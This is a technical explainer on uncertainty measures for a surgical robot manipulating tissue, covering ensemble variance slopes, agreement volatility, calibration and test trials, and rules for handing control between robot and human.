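In the main trials, the robot decides whether to ask for help using only $u(1)$, the first slope. This slope is calculated from the models' proposals before and after the first movement, so the robot always makes that movement unchecked. That movement could be a large part of the task. In simulation, Thach and colleagues found that DeformerNet needed an average of only 1.4 to 1.9 movements, depending on the object's shape and stiffness, though real tissue may take more.

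### The 30 calibration trials

To set up a trial, an operator moved the tissue by remote control, recorded the resulting shape as the goal, and put the tissue back. The robot then tried to reproduce the shape without any record of how the operator had made it.

Thompson, Koe and colleagues ran 30 such trials on chicken muscle and compared the successes with the failures using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. It has no intuitive unit, but for two bell curves of equal width it equals $d^2/2$, where $d$ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The table's last two columns use this formula to show what each figure would mean if the trials had followed such curves.

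| Measure | KL divergence between successes and failures | Equivalent distance between centres | Share misclassified by a threshold halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional variance | 0.357 | 0.8 standard deviations | 34% |
| Rotational variance | 0.507 | 1.0 | 31% |
| First slope, position | 3.107 | 2.5 | 11% |
| First slope, rotation | 4.078 | 2.9 | 8% |

Variance tended to fall further in successful trials than in failed ones. On these figures, the slope of the variance is a useful predictor of failure, whereas its level is a weak one.

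The comparison doesn't seem to be like for like, because the variance values come from across the trajectories while the slopes come from the first step alone. Variance at the first step might have separated the trials better than variance across the trajectories did. With only 30 trials, the KL divergence also depends heavily on how one smooths the data into a distribution.

Thompson, Koe and colleagues' evidence that the slope of the variance predicts failure better than its level comes entirely from these 30 trials. In the 40 trials that followed, they tested only how well the slope works, and did not test a threshold on the variance itself.

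### Thresholds that require variance to fall

Thompson, Koe and colleagues used the calibration trials to choose thresholds of −0.310 for the positional slope and −0.487 for the rotational slope. A slope above its threshold triggers a request for help. Because both thresholds are negative, the robot asks for help when disagreement rises, stays level or falls too slowly.

Four invented trials show how the positional threshold works:

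| Trial | Variance before the first movement | Variance after it | Slope | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 | Continues |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 | Continues |
| C | 1.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 | Asks for help |
| D | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.15 | Asks for help |

After the first movement, the models disagree more in trial A than in trial C, yet the robot continues in A and asks for help in C, as intended. Trial D shows that the rule fails when variance starts below 0.310. Variance can't be negative, so it can't then fall by 0.310, and the robot will ask for help however closely the models agree. Also letting the robot continue whenever variance is very low would avoid this, but Thompson, Koe and colleagues did not test such a rule. How much this flaw matters depends on how often real trials start that low.

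### Forty trials on chicken and bovine tissue

The main test used the same thresholds in 20 new trials on chicken muscle and 20 on bovine tissue. The robot would have failed in 21 of the 40 if left alone. The table gives the errors for each threshold separately and for the two combined, where crossing either one triggers a request.

| Threshold | Missed failures, chicken (of 11) | Missed failures, bovine (of 10) | Missed failures, total (of 21) | Needless requests, chicken (of 9) | Needless requests, bovine (of 10) | Needless requests, total (of 19) |
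|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Rotation | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The slope clearly helps predict failure. With the positional threshold, the robot asked for help in 19 of the 21 trials that needed it and in 4 of the 19 that didn't. If it had asked equally often but at random, it would have caught about 12 of the 21 failures. The thresholds also worked on a kind of tissue that wasn't used to set them, which is good evidence that the result wasn't a fluke of the calibration data.

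Using both thresholds prevented one more failure than using position alone, but it led to five more needless requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is.

The paper's main result is a rise in success from 47.5% to 95%, but that rate includes the trials in which the robot asked for help, all of which a person finished. With the positional threshold, 38 of 40 trials succeeded, and a person completed 23 of them. A robot that asked for help every time would have scored 100% by this count, if the person always succeeded.

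Thompson, Koe and colleagues write that the positional threshold allowed autonomous work in about 78.9% of trials. This percentage counts only the 19 trials that needed no help, of which the robot completed 15 autonomously. Across all 40 trials, the robot worked without asking for help in 17 (42.5%) and failed in two of those.

Because the samples are small, the standard 95% confidence intervals for the positional threshold are wide, running from 1% to 30% for missed failures and from 6% to 46% for needless requests. A hospital would need much narrower ranges to decide how many robots one surgeon could supervise.

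The trials also do not establish that position is a better signal than rotation. In 40 new trials, the rotational threshold made 10 errors and the positional threshold made 6. The counts imply that rotation alone triggered a needless request in five trials and position alone in one. If the two signals were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 22% of the time. In the calibration trials, rotation had the larger KL divergence, which suggested that it was the better signal.

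### Dropout and a task with two arms

Thompson, Koe and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which needs only one network instead of an ensemble. They added dropout to DeformerNet's last layer at rates of 25%, 50% and 75%, and drew 100 outputs for each prediction. The resulting policy failed all 10 of its physical trials. They conclude in their abstract that ensembles give a stronger signal of success or failure, but the dropout policy had no successful trials to compare with its failures. The experiment therefore can't show whether dropout variance, or its slope, could predict failure in a policy that worked.

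Another 10 trials used two arms and the same thresholds. A person controlled the left arm throughout, while DeformerNet controlled the right arm and could hand control of it to the person. Only one trial needed help. The positional threshold triggered a request in that trial and in six of the nine others. The rotational threshold triggered one request, in the trial that needed help.

The positional threshold had produced fewer errors than the rotational one with one arm, but it produced more in this task. Thompson, Koe and colleagues conclude that it is too cautious here and would need recalibration. They consider the rotational threshold to have transferred, but the sample contained only one real failure, so it could have missed at most one. The slope may also mean something different here, because the person's arm can reshape the tissue between the two measurements. Variance could then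 fail to drop for reasons unrelated to the policy.

All of these trials come from one laboratory at the University of Utah, which also developed DeformerNet. The main trials check the slope at one time step, so they don't test whether it could detect a failure that begins later, such as tissue slipping from the gripper on the third movement.

### Why a slope might help

Thompson, Koe and colleagues found that the slope worked without testing why. One hypothesis is that it removes a baseline that differs from trial to trial. Suppose the variance at step $t$ is $b + c_t$, where $b$ depends on things that stay the same during the trial, such as the tissue's general shape or the camera angle, and $c_t$ depends on how well the task is going. The slope is then

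$$(b+c_1)-(b+c_0)=c_1-c_0$$

and $b$ disappears. If $b$ varies widely between trials, it can hide $c_t$ in the raw variance. Real tissue scanned by a real camera would plausibly give every trial a large $b$ of its own when the models have only ever seen simulated boxes. Subtraction could also cancel some of the noise from having only five models.

*Denoising Tells When to Replan* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect support using a different kind of variance. It studied policies that refine random noise into an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. Feng, Cheng and colleagues measured how much each action still changed during the last refinements, and had the robot stop and replan before the first action whose variance was too high. Typical variances differed between tasks and between runs, so a threshold that was strict in one run was lenient in another. On CALVIN,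 a simulated benchmark with five tasks in a row, the robot completed an average of 3.9 tasks when it always carried out the same number of actions before replanning. It averaged between 3.6 and 3.7 with each of three fixed variance thresholds, and 4.0 with a threshold set relative to the run's own recent variance.

This fits the idea that a run's own history is a better baseline than a fixed number. But it doesn't show that subtraction is the right way to use that history, and Feng and colleagues were deciding when to replan, not predicting failure. On another benchmark, LIBERO, they found that a wide range of fixed thresholds worked about equally well, so using a run's history may matter much more in some settings than in others.

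A second hypothesis is that the slope measures progress toward the goal. DeformerNet proposes large movements when the tissue is far from its goal and tiny ones when it is close, and tiny movements can't differ much across models. Variance should therefore fall sharply if the first movement brings the tissue near its goal. If the gripper has a poor hold and the tissue barely approaches the goal, the proposed movements stay large and so does the variance. The slope would then predict failure because it reflects the first movement's success or failure, even if the models' epistemic uncertainty hasn't changed.

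Both hypotheses could be partly true, and a simple test would help separate them. The robot already computes its average proposed movement, so researchers could check whether the drop in that movement's size predicts failure as well as the drop in variance does. If it does, the alarm would need only one of the five models. A similar check was informative for the walking robot, where disagreement was compared with the size of the predicted movement. The test is more important here because the missing transpose in the rotation formula may not be a misprint, and a spread calculated without the transpose would largely measure movement size.

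### Rising variance in a vision-language-action policy

*LM-X* (Lou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also uses a change in variance as a warning, but in a much larger system. It trains a VLA policy with about 6 billion parameters on more than 20,000 hours of real-robot recordings, including over 1,000 hours of failed attempts. The policy turns noise into actions through a series of small corrections. It predicts a direction and a variance for each correction, and carries the variances forward into a total for the finished action. The uncertainty $U_t$ is the average of this total over the action's dimensions, and the warning signal is $G_t = U_t - U_{t-1}$.

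$G_t$ is calculated with the same subtraction as in the surgical trials, but from a different quantity. LM-X is a single model, so $U_t$ doesn't measure disagreement between models. It is the model's estimate of how large its errors tend to be in situations like the current one. Lou and colleagues train it with the Gaussian likelihood, the type of loss that avoided the collapse to zero in the simulated walking robot, and they state that $U_t$ doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty. It could therefore be low in a completely unfamiliar situation. $G_t$ isn't a second-order measure as this reference uses the term, but comparing it with $U_t$ still tests whether a change can be more useful than a level.

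The surgical robot asks for help when variance doesn't fall enough after one movement, whereas LM-X monitors the whole run for sharp rises. LM-X raises an alarm only after three threshold crossings in a row, so a single noisy reading can't set it off.

Researchers disagree about how much to smooth such signals. Lee and Har average their disagreement score over a sliding window to detect persistent disagreement and ignore brief fluctuations. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) instead uses the maximum over sliding windows, because averaging over a run can hide short spikes near the start of a failure. A slope is the most sensitive of these measures to both short-lived changes and noise, which is presumably why LM-X requires the three crossings.

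In simulated tasks, Lou and colleagues saw variance spike repeatedly in failed runs, while in successful runs it stayed lower and smoother after the start. Spikes often coincided with visible hesitation. In one task, variance rose as the gripper wavered before grasping a piece of bread, fell once the gripper closed, and rose again as the robot hesitated to let go over the basket.

The quantitative test used 10 recorded failures from each of seven real-world tasks, with the threshold set so that 10% of successful validation runs would produce a false alarm. The first alarm came an average of 1.54 seconds before the failure began, compared with 0.93 seconds for an otherwise identical model without the large-scale pretraining. One and a half seconds might be enough for a robot to slow down or stop, but it is very little time for a person to understand the scene and take control.

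The level was useful too. Lou and colleagues used $U_t$ itself to pick out the action chunks with the largest errors, roughly the worst tenth. Its average precision was 0.59, compared with about 0.1 for random guessing. They reserve the slope for warnings because it reacts to the onset of trouble and then resets. In a precision assembly task, the slope crossed its threshold while the robot was aiming for a part, then dropped back after a secure grasp, even though the level was still high. It crossed again as the robot began to insert the part, and the insertion succeeded. Both crossings marked difficult moments in a run that was going well, so a robot that asked for help at each one would have asked twice without needing to.

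Lou and colleagues don't compare an alarm based on the slope of the variance with one based on its level. They report how early the warnings came but not how many failures had one, so the average lead time could be long even if many failures were missed. The alarms also had no effect on the robot, which didn't stop or call for a person when one went off.

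## Agreement volatility: how it is defined and what it can detect

Thompson, Jordan and colleagues derive agreement volatility from the gradient of the ensemble variance, and it is available before the robot moves. In the surgical trials, by contrast, the robot had to move once before it had a variance slope to act on.

### The gradient of ensemble variance

The derivation starts from the ensemble variance, written as a function of the input $x$ for $M$ models with outputs $f_i(x)$ and mean output $\bar f(x)$:

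$$V(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert f_i(x)-\bar f(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is a long list of numbers. According to Deep Paper, a website of machine-written research summaries, the system again uses five copies of DeformerNet, whose input has 3,072 coordinates for the tissue's current shape (three for each of 1,024 points) and another 3,072 for the goal. For position, each output $f_i$ is a proposed movement with three components.

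The derivative of model $i$ is its Jacobian $J_i$, a table with one row per output and one column per input. Each entry gives the change in one component of the proposed movement when one coordinate changes by one unit. Differentiating the squared distances gives

$$\nabla V(x)=\frac{2}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(J_i-\bar J)^\top\big(f_i(x)-\bar f(x)\big)$$

where $\bar J$ is the average Jacobian. The part containing $\bar J$ equals $\bar J^\top$ times the sum of all the deviations from the mean, and deviations from a mean always sum to zero. It therefore drops out:

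$$\nabla V(x)=\frac{2}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}J_i^\top\big(f_i(x)-\bar f(x)\big)$$

The factor $f_i-\bar f$ is the vector from the group's average proposal to model $i$'s proposal. Multiplying it by $J_i^\top$ gives one number per input coordinate. The number is positive if raising that coordinate would move the model's proposal further in the direction it already deviates, and negative if it would move the proposal back. Dividing the sum by $M$ averages these numbers across the models, and the 2 comes from differentiating a square. Agreement volatility is the length of the resulting vector, $\lVert\nabla V\rVert$.

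The first version of the gradient is less convenient to compute but easier to interpret. Volatility is above zero only if the models currently disagree and also respond differently to the same change in the input. The limits described below follow mathematically from these two conditions and are illustrated with invented numbers. They are not findings from the robot trials.

Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, yields $J_i^\top(f_i-\bar f)$ in one backward pass through each model, so there is no need to compute the full Jacobians. A backward pass typically takes about twice as long as a forward one, so positional volatility takes roughly three times as long to compute as variance alone, and rotation needs a second backward pass. Nudging the current shape's coordinates one at a time would take 3,072 extra runs of every model. The backward pass takes little compute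 for a small network like DeformerNet. For a policy with billions of parameters, it also requires keeping every layer's intermediate results in memory, and if the policy refines its action over many steps, the pass has to go back through every step.

### Two pairs of models with the same variance

Suppose one pair of models outputs $f=x$ and $f=-x$, and another pair outputs the constants 0.1 and −0.1. At $x=0.1$, both pairs output 0.1 and −0.1, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01.

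The first pair has Jacobians of 1 and −1, so its gradient is

$$\frac{2}{2}\big[(1)(0.1)+(-1)(-0.1)\big]=0.2$$

The second pair's Jacobians are 0, so its gradient is also 0. If $x$ rises to 0.2, the first pair's variance quadruples to 0.04, while the second pair's stays at 0.01. Agreement volatility distinguishes the two pairs at $x=0.1$, where their variances are equal.

Volatility is zero whenever models disagree by a constant amount, as the constant pair does, whether or not the disagreement is harmless. It is harmless when each model always passes a post on its own preferred side, but not when the models disagree by the same large amount throughout an unfamiliar region. Volatility can add information to variance, but a robot that used volatility alone would miss steady disagreement of any size.

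The gradient also connects the two second-order measures. For a small change in the input,

$$V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)\approx\nabla V(x_t)\cdot(x_{t+1}-x_t)$$

The left side is the variance slope, which depends on the gradient only in the direction the input moved, but volatility is the steepest slope per unit of movement in any direction.

Taking the length of the gradient discards its sign. In the first pair, a move from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the variance to 0.0025 and a move to 0.15 raises it to 0.0225, but the volatility at 0.1 is 0.2 in both cases. The sign was essential in the earlier surgical trials, because the robot continued only if the variance had fallen far enough. High volatility could mean that the next movement will take the tissue into or out of unfamiliar shapes.

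An engineer could recover the sign by predicting the next input and multiplying the predicted change by the gradient. This approximation holds only for small movements, so it would work poorly for DeformerNet, which often finishes a task in one or two large movements.

### Sensor noise and units

When the input contains random noise, volatility can serve as an error bar on the variance. If a depth camera adds independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate, the standard deviation of the measured variance is approximately $\sigma\lVert\nabla V\rVert$. With a volatility of 12 mm² per mm and camera errors of 0.5 mm, a variance of 20 mm² would fluctuate by about 6 mm² from one scan to the next, even if the tissue never moved.

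When real tissue deforms, neighbouring points move together, unlike under camera noise. Suppose the variance has a gradient of 1 mm² per mm in the same direction at each of 100 neighbouring points. Their combined volatility is $\sqrt{100}=10$, but if the whole patch moves 1 mm in that direction, the variance rises by 100 mm². If half the gradients point the opposite way, the volatility is still 10, but the same movement leaves the variance unchanged. Two tissue samples with equal volatility can therefore show very different changes in variance under a realistic deformation.

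The small ensemble also biases the volatility upward. Five models give only a rough estimate of each of the gradient's 3,072 entries, and squaring the entries keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling out. If every true entry were zero and the typical error were 0.1, the volatility would still be about $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}\approx5.5$. A threshold set from past runs could account for this bias if it stays about the same across inputs.

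Volatility combines the units of the output and the input, so positional volatility is in mm² per mm. Switching from millimetres to metres divides the variance by a million but the volatility by only a thousand, so thresholds on the two need different conversions. A point cloud has one unit for all its coordinates, but a policy that takes both pixel values and joint angles has no natural way to combine them into one length, so its volatility would depend on how the engineer scaled each input.

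### The rotational version

Deep Paper reports that rotational volatility is likewise the gradient of a disagreement based on geodesic distance. If the new measure averages the angles without squaring them, as Thompson, Koe and colleagues did in their earlier trials, the disagreement is $D=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the angle between model $i$'s rotation $R_i$ and the average rotation $\bar R$. Its derivative with respect to one input coordinate $x_k$ is

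$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial x_k}=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{2\sin\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_k}\mathrm{Tr}\big(R_i^\top\bar R\big)$$

The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, increases as the two rotations get closer. Its derivative is positive when increasing the coordinate would bring model $i$'s rotation closer to the average, and the minus sign makes this a decrease in disagreement. Unlike in the positional formula, the change in the average doesn't generally cancel, because $1/\sin\theta_i$ gives each model a different weight.

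For example, suppose two models propose turns of $x$ and $-x$ degrees about the same axis, where $x$ is a coordinate in millimetres. The average is no turn, so the disagreement is $|x|$ degrees, and its gradient has size 1 everywhere except at $x=0$. If the models instead propose positions $x$ and $-x$, the gradient has size $2|x|$, which shrinks as they approach agreement. Rotational and positional volatility therefore behave differently when the models nearly agree.

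The rotational formula is also harder to compute when the models nearly agree. At perfect agreement, $\sin\theta_i$ is zero and the gradient is undefined. The average rotation can cause a similar problem, because common software for differentiating a singular value decomposition divides by differences between squared singular values. When one model turns 10° left and another 10° right, two singular values are equal, so the divisor is zero. An engineer has to handle these cases explicitly, or the robot may receive an invalid number.

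### From a gradient to a map of the tissue

One gradient contains a separate entry for every coordinate, so it can show where on the tissue a small change would most affect the disagreement. Deep Paper describes the score for a point $p$ as the length of the gradient at that point:

$$s_p=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial p_x}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial p_y}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial p_z}\right)^2}$$

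Three invented points illustrate the calculation:

| Point | Gradient in x, y, z (mm² per mm) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the gripper | (6, −8, 0) | 10 |
| On a fold | (0, 3, 4) | 5 |
| On a flat area | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

The volatility of the three points together is $\sqrt{10^2+5^2+1^2}\approx11.2$. A display can colour each point by its score. In the maps that Deep Paper describes, stronger green marks higher volatility on chicken tissue. Thompson, Jordan and colleagues present such maps as a way to see which regions of the input cause uncertainty.

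The gradient only identifies the regions where a small shift would change the disagreement, which may not be the regions that produced it. Suppose two models output $x_1+3x_2$ and $-(x_1+3x_2)$, and the input is $x_1=10$, $x_2=0$. The variance is 100, all of it due to $x_1$, since setting $x_1$ to zero would remove it. The gradient is 20 for $x_1$ and 60 for $x_2$, so a map based on these scores would highlight $x_2$ most strongly even though it contributes nothing to the variance at this input.

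A map can also miss a cause that changes in discrete steps, such as DeformerNet's label on the points nearest the gripper. A slight shift can change which points are labelled, but the derivative with respect to the coordinates is taken with the labels held fixed. If the new system keeps those labels, its map only partly reflects how sensitive the models are to a different grasp. Poor grasps were one of the conditions under which the earlier robot failed.

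### Other methods of attributing uncertainty

Differentiating an uncertainty estimate predates agreement volatility. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, took the gradient of each with respect to every input, and averaged the gradients' magnitudes over a test set. In their artificial data, the epistemic gradient identified the input that determined the shape of a curve, and the aleatoric gradient identified the input that determined the amount of noise. Their scores describe a whole dataset, whereas a tissue map describes a single scan.

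*Gradient Based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) pursues the same aim for images by mapping the regions that contribute most to a prediction's uncertainty. It warns against simply reusing the gradient methods that explain a classifier's answer. Its supplement lists properties that a good attribution should have, including completeness, which means that the scores add up to the total uncertainty. Agreement volatility doesn't have this property, because the three scores in the table are in mm² per mm and can't sum to a variance in mm².

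Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested plain gradients of ensemble variance in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024). They trained ten networks on each of seven datasets, ranked the inputs by their attribution scores, and replaced them one at a time, starting with the highest. With a good ranking, the variance falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. The plain gradient had the largest area of nine methods on every dataset, averaging 0.482 compared with 0.269 for the best method. On the one robot-arm dataset, it scored 0.482 and the best method scored 0.357. It also ranked last on every dataset when they repeated the test with Monte Carlo dropout.

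Their own approach explains each model's output separately and computes how the explanations vary together across the ensemble. "Second-order" in their title has another meaning and refers to pairs of inputs. For linear models, the score for inputs $j$ and $k$ is the covariance of the models' weights on them, multiplied by $x_jx_k$. In the example above, the method assigns 100 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, and the scores sum to the variance of the models' outputs.

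This is fairly strong evidence against reading a gradient map as a breakdown of the current uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the alternatives would work better on tissue. Multiplying the gradient by the input's value alone lowered the average from 0.482 to 0.338, about two-thirds of the way to the best score. That multiplication makes sense for a table of measurements centred on typical values, but in a point cloud the result depends on where the origin is, and a point at the origin would score zero however much the models disagreed about it. The plain gradient doesn't depend on the origin, which is an advantage here.

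Bley and colleagues also showed one way to check a map. They trained five image classifiers on photographs of faces, leaving out every image with eyeglasses. In new images with eyeglasses, their method attributed much of the uncertainty to the eyeglasses, and that share fell after further training on the omitted images. They did the same with hats. They chose the 100 test images whose uncertainty fell most after the extra training, which made a clear result more likely. A surgical version of this test could leave one kind of fold or grasp out of the simulated training data and check whether the map highlights it.

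Even an accurate map shows only where volatility is high. High volatility beside the gripper could result from a poor grasp, the gripper blocking the camera, or a noisy scan, and an operator would respond differently to each. *Human-Interpretable Uncertainty Explanations for Point Cloud Registration* (Gaus, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that divides the uncertainty in aligning two scans among known sources of error, including sensor noise, errors in the estimated pose, and partial overlap caused by occlusion.

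### Agreement by coincidence

Variance is low when models have learned the same thing, but also when their outputs happen to cross. For example, the models $f=x$ and $f=-x$ agree only at $x=0$. Volatility does not detect this fragile agreement at the crossing itself, though that seems a natural use for it, because the variance $x^2$ and its gradient $2x$ are both zero there.

The same is true whenever any number of models agree exactly. If every $f_i$ equals $\bar f$, every term in the gradient of the variance is zero. This follows from variance never being negative: zero is its minimum, and a smooth function has zero gradient at a minimum. Positional volatility therefore can't distinguish models that agree exactly by coincidence from models that agree because they have all learned the correct output.

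The second derivative can differ between them. At an exact agreement it is

$$\nabla^2V=\frac{2}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(J_i-\bar J)^\top(J_i-\bar J)$$

which measures how differently the models respond to changes in the input. For $f=x$ and $f=-x$ it equals $1^2+(-1)^2=2$. For two identical models it is zero.

An, Moon and colleagues (2021) use an equivalent result in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*. Their models predict the total future reward of an action, and training pushes all of them towards the same prediction for actions in the dataset. An and colleagues show that if the predictions match exactly there, their variance a small distance $k$ away in direction $w$ is approximately $k^2w^\top\mathrm{Var}(\nabla Q)w$, where $\nabla Q$ is the gradient of a model's prediction with respect to the action. If the gradients are nearly the same in some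 direction, the predictions stay close for unfamiliar actions in that direction. On one dataset, from a simulated hopping robot, a plain ensemble needed 500 models to learn stably. Adding a training term that pushed the gradients apart cut the number of models needed to as little as a tenth.

Their work also complicates the use of the second derivative as an alarm. The agreement in their analysis comes from training, not coincidence, but they deliberately make the second derivative large around it. The second derivative distinguishes agreement across a region from agreement at a single point, but it can't always distinguish an isolated training example from a chance crossing.

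Exact agreement should be rare in a surgical ensemble, because 12 equalities must hold at once for five models to agree on all three components of a movement. Local minima, where the variance is above zero but lower than at all nearby inputs, are a more common problem. The gradient is zero there too. Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, note that ensemble variance tends to have such minima far from the training data, especially when the ensemble is small, and illustrate them with two models and a single input.

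Suh and colleagues also found indirect evidence of the problem while planning movements for a simulated cart that swings up a pole. Following the gradient of a penalty based on ensemble disagreement ended with worse plans than a slower method that samples many plans without using a gradient. They attribute this to local minima in the variance.

Suh and colleagues instead use a smoothed distance to the training data. With a single training example, the gradient of half the squared distance is as long as the distance, so it grows as the input becomes less familiar, whether or not any models agree. With many examples, the gradient can still vanish, for instance halfway between two of them, but as the smoothing decreases, gradient descent almost always ends at a training example. Computing the distance to every example is slow, so they train a network to estimate the gradient directly. But the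 measure depends only on familiarity, and unfamiliar inputs are sometimes harmless.

### The gradient of the standard deviation

Close to a coincidence, the square root of the variance is more informative than the variance. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\sqrt{V}=\frac{\nabla V}{2\sqrt{V}}$$

For $f=x$ and $f=-x$ the values near the crossing are:

| $x$ | Variance | Gradient of variance | Standard deviation | Gradient of standard deviation |
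|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The gradient of the variance shrinks as the models approach agreement, but the gradient of the standard deviation keeps its full size until they agree exactly. It also has simpler units. For position, these are millimetres per millimetre, so a value of 1 means that moving a point by 1 mm can change the models' spread by 1 mm. Depeweg and colleagues similarly chose the standard deviation to keep the uncertainty in the same units as the prediction.

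This gradient equals the volatility divided by twice the standard deviation, so a decision rule that receives both variance and volatility needs no new measurement. A rule that only adds weighted inputs can't compute this ratio from the raw values, but if it receives their logarithms, it can compute the logarithm of the ratio by subtraction.

However, the ratio can be large even when the disagreement is trivial. Suppose two models output $0.001\sin(1000x)$ and its negative. Their standard deviation never exceeds 0.001, but its gradient reaches 1, the same as in the table. Well-trained networks could plausibly differ by small ripples like these, so an alarm based on this gradient might go off where the models agree well enough for any practical purpose.

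A more direct test is to shift the input randomly by realistic amounts and average the resulting variances. For small shifts with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, the average is approximately

$$V(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2V(x)\big)$$

so it includes the second derivative without anyone having to compute it. With $\sigma=0.1$, the crossing models have an average variance of 0.01 at $x=0$, while the rippling models never exceed 0.000001. Ten shifts of a five-model ensemble take 50 forward passes and no backpropagation. The shifts can also imitate real deformations by moving whole patches of tissue together. A comparison on the surgical robot would show whether the gradient offers anything beyond this simpler calculation.

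### Inputs that every model ignores

The second derivative can reveal a coincidence, but no derivative can reveal an input that no model uses. If no model's output depends on coordinate $x_k$, then column $k$ of every Jacobian is zero. The variance doesn't change with $x_k$, so entry $k$ of its gradient is zero, as are all higher derivatives involving $x_k$.

The same problem arises when the models use the coordinate but all respond to it in the same way. Suppose two models output $x_1+h(x_2)$ and $-x_1+h(x_2)$, where $h$ is any function they both learned. Their mean is $h(x_2)$ and their variance is $x_1^2$. If $h$ is badly wrong for unfamiliar values of $x_2$, both models make the same error, and neither the variance nor the volatility reflects it.

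Bley and colleagues prove a version of this result for their own attribution method and treat it as an advantage. If no model uses an input, that input can't explain why the models disagree, so its score should be zero. This is correct for explaining an ensemble, but the input that the models ignore may be the one that causes a robot to fail.

This partly answers the question left open by the slippery-floor experiment. The three predictors in that experiment barely used the block's motion, so the gradient of their disagreement with respect to that motion would probably also have been close to zero.

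An input that never varied in training doesn't always lead to this outcome. Depeweg and colleagues studied data from a ship's gas turbine in which the temperature and pressure of the incoming air never changed. The model's average prediction hardly depended on either, but its epistemic uncertainty was highly sensitive to both. Something similar can happen in an ensemble if a constant input is centred at zero. The data then carry no information about the weights attached to that input, so those weights can keep their random starting values, which differ between models. Any change in the input would make the models disagree. But many training methods also shrink unused weights towards zero, in which case the disagreement fades and all the models ignore the input.

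Some causes of failure aren't in the input. Thompson, Jordan and colleagues say that learned policies fail partly because tissue varies in geometry and stiffness. A gradient can respond to geometry because it is in the point cloud, but stiffness has no coordinate of its own. A stiff piece of tissue and a soft one with the same shape, goal and grasp therefore produce the same variance and volatility until the robot pulls and the camera records how far each has moved.

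## Handing control between robot and human when uncertainty changes

A system that measures uncertainty also needs a rule for deciding when the robot should hand control to a person. In the 40 surgical trials, the robot applied a threshold to the variance slope once, after its first movement. If a person took over, they finished the task. Thompson, Jordan and colleagues designed their later system, VAD-Net (Volatility-Aware DeformerNet), to transfer control in both directions, so the robot can resume work after the person deals with the difficulty.

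### From four numbers to one decision

VAD-Net computes ensemble variance and agreement volatility for both position and rotation. A support vector machine uses these four numbers to choose between autonomy and teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's arm remotely.

A support vector machine is a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of labelled examples, here situations in which the robot needs help and situations in which it doesn't. In the simplest version, the boundary is flat. The classifier computes a score $s(z)=w\cdot z+b$ from the measurements $z$, using learned weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and selects teleoperation if the score is positive. If several boundaries would separate the examples, training selects the one with the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side, which are called the support vectors.

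Real groups overlap, so training has to tolerate some errors. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2+\sum_i C_i\max\big(0,\,1-y_i\,s(z_i)\big)$$

where $y_i$ is +1 if example $i$ needed help and −1 if it didn't. A small $\lVert w\rVert$ means a wide gap, and the sum penalises examples that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. $C_i$ is the price of getting example $i$ wrong. Raising it for the examples that needed help shifts the boundary so that the robot asks more often.

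VAD-Net assigns a penalty $c_f$ to a missed failure and $c_h$ to a needless request, and is meant to minimize the expected total penalty. A support vector machine usually incorporates two such penalties by setting $C_i$ to $c_f$ for examples that needed help and to $c_h$ for the rest.

Suppose training produced the score 0.1 × variance + 0.2 × volatility − 4, for position only. With these invented weights, four situations would come out as follows:

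| Situation | Variance (mm²) | Volatility (mm² per mm) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, stable disagreement | 20 | 4 | −1.2 | Autonomy |
| Moderate disagreement, sensitive to the input | 20 | 15 | +1 | Teleoperation |
| Large disagreement that nearby inputs don't change | 50 | 0 | +1 | Teleoperation |
| Exact agreement by coincidence | 0 | 0 | −4 | Autonomy |

A rule based on variance alone would treat the first two situations alike, and one based on volatility alone would miss the third. Neither measure detects the fourth, alone or combined with the other.

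### One trial from request to resumed autonomy

In one trial on chicken tissue, volatility is high at the start, and the classifier gives control to the person, who adjusts the tissue or the grasp. Meanwhile, the camera keeps scanning and the system keeps computing the four numbers, but the robot doesn't carry out the models' proposals. Once volatility falls far enough for the score to cross the boundary, the robot takes over again and finishes the task.

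Handing control back to the robot adds a risk that the earlier system didn't have. A low score could mean that the person has fixed the problem, or only that the tissue is close to its goal, where the proposed movements are small and so differ less. A person who moved the tissue most of the way would therefore lower the variance even if the original difficulty remained. A weak grip might also go undetected, because the scan records the tissue's shape, not how firmly the gripper holds it.

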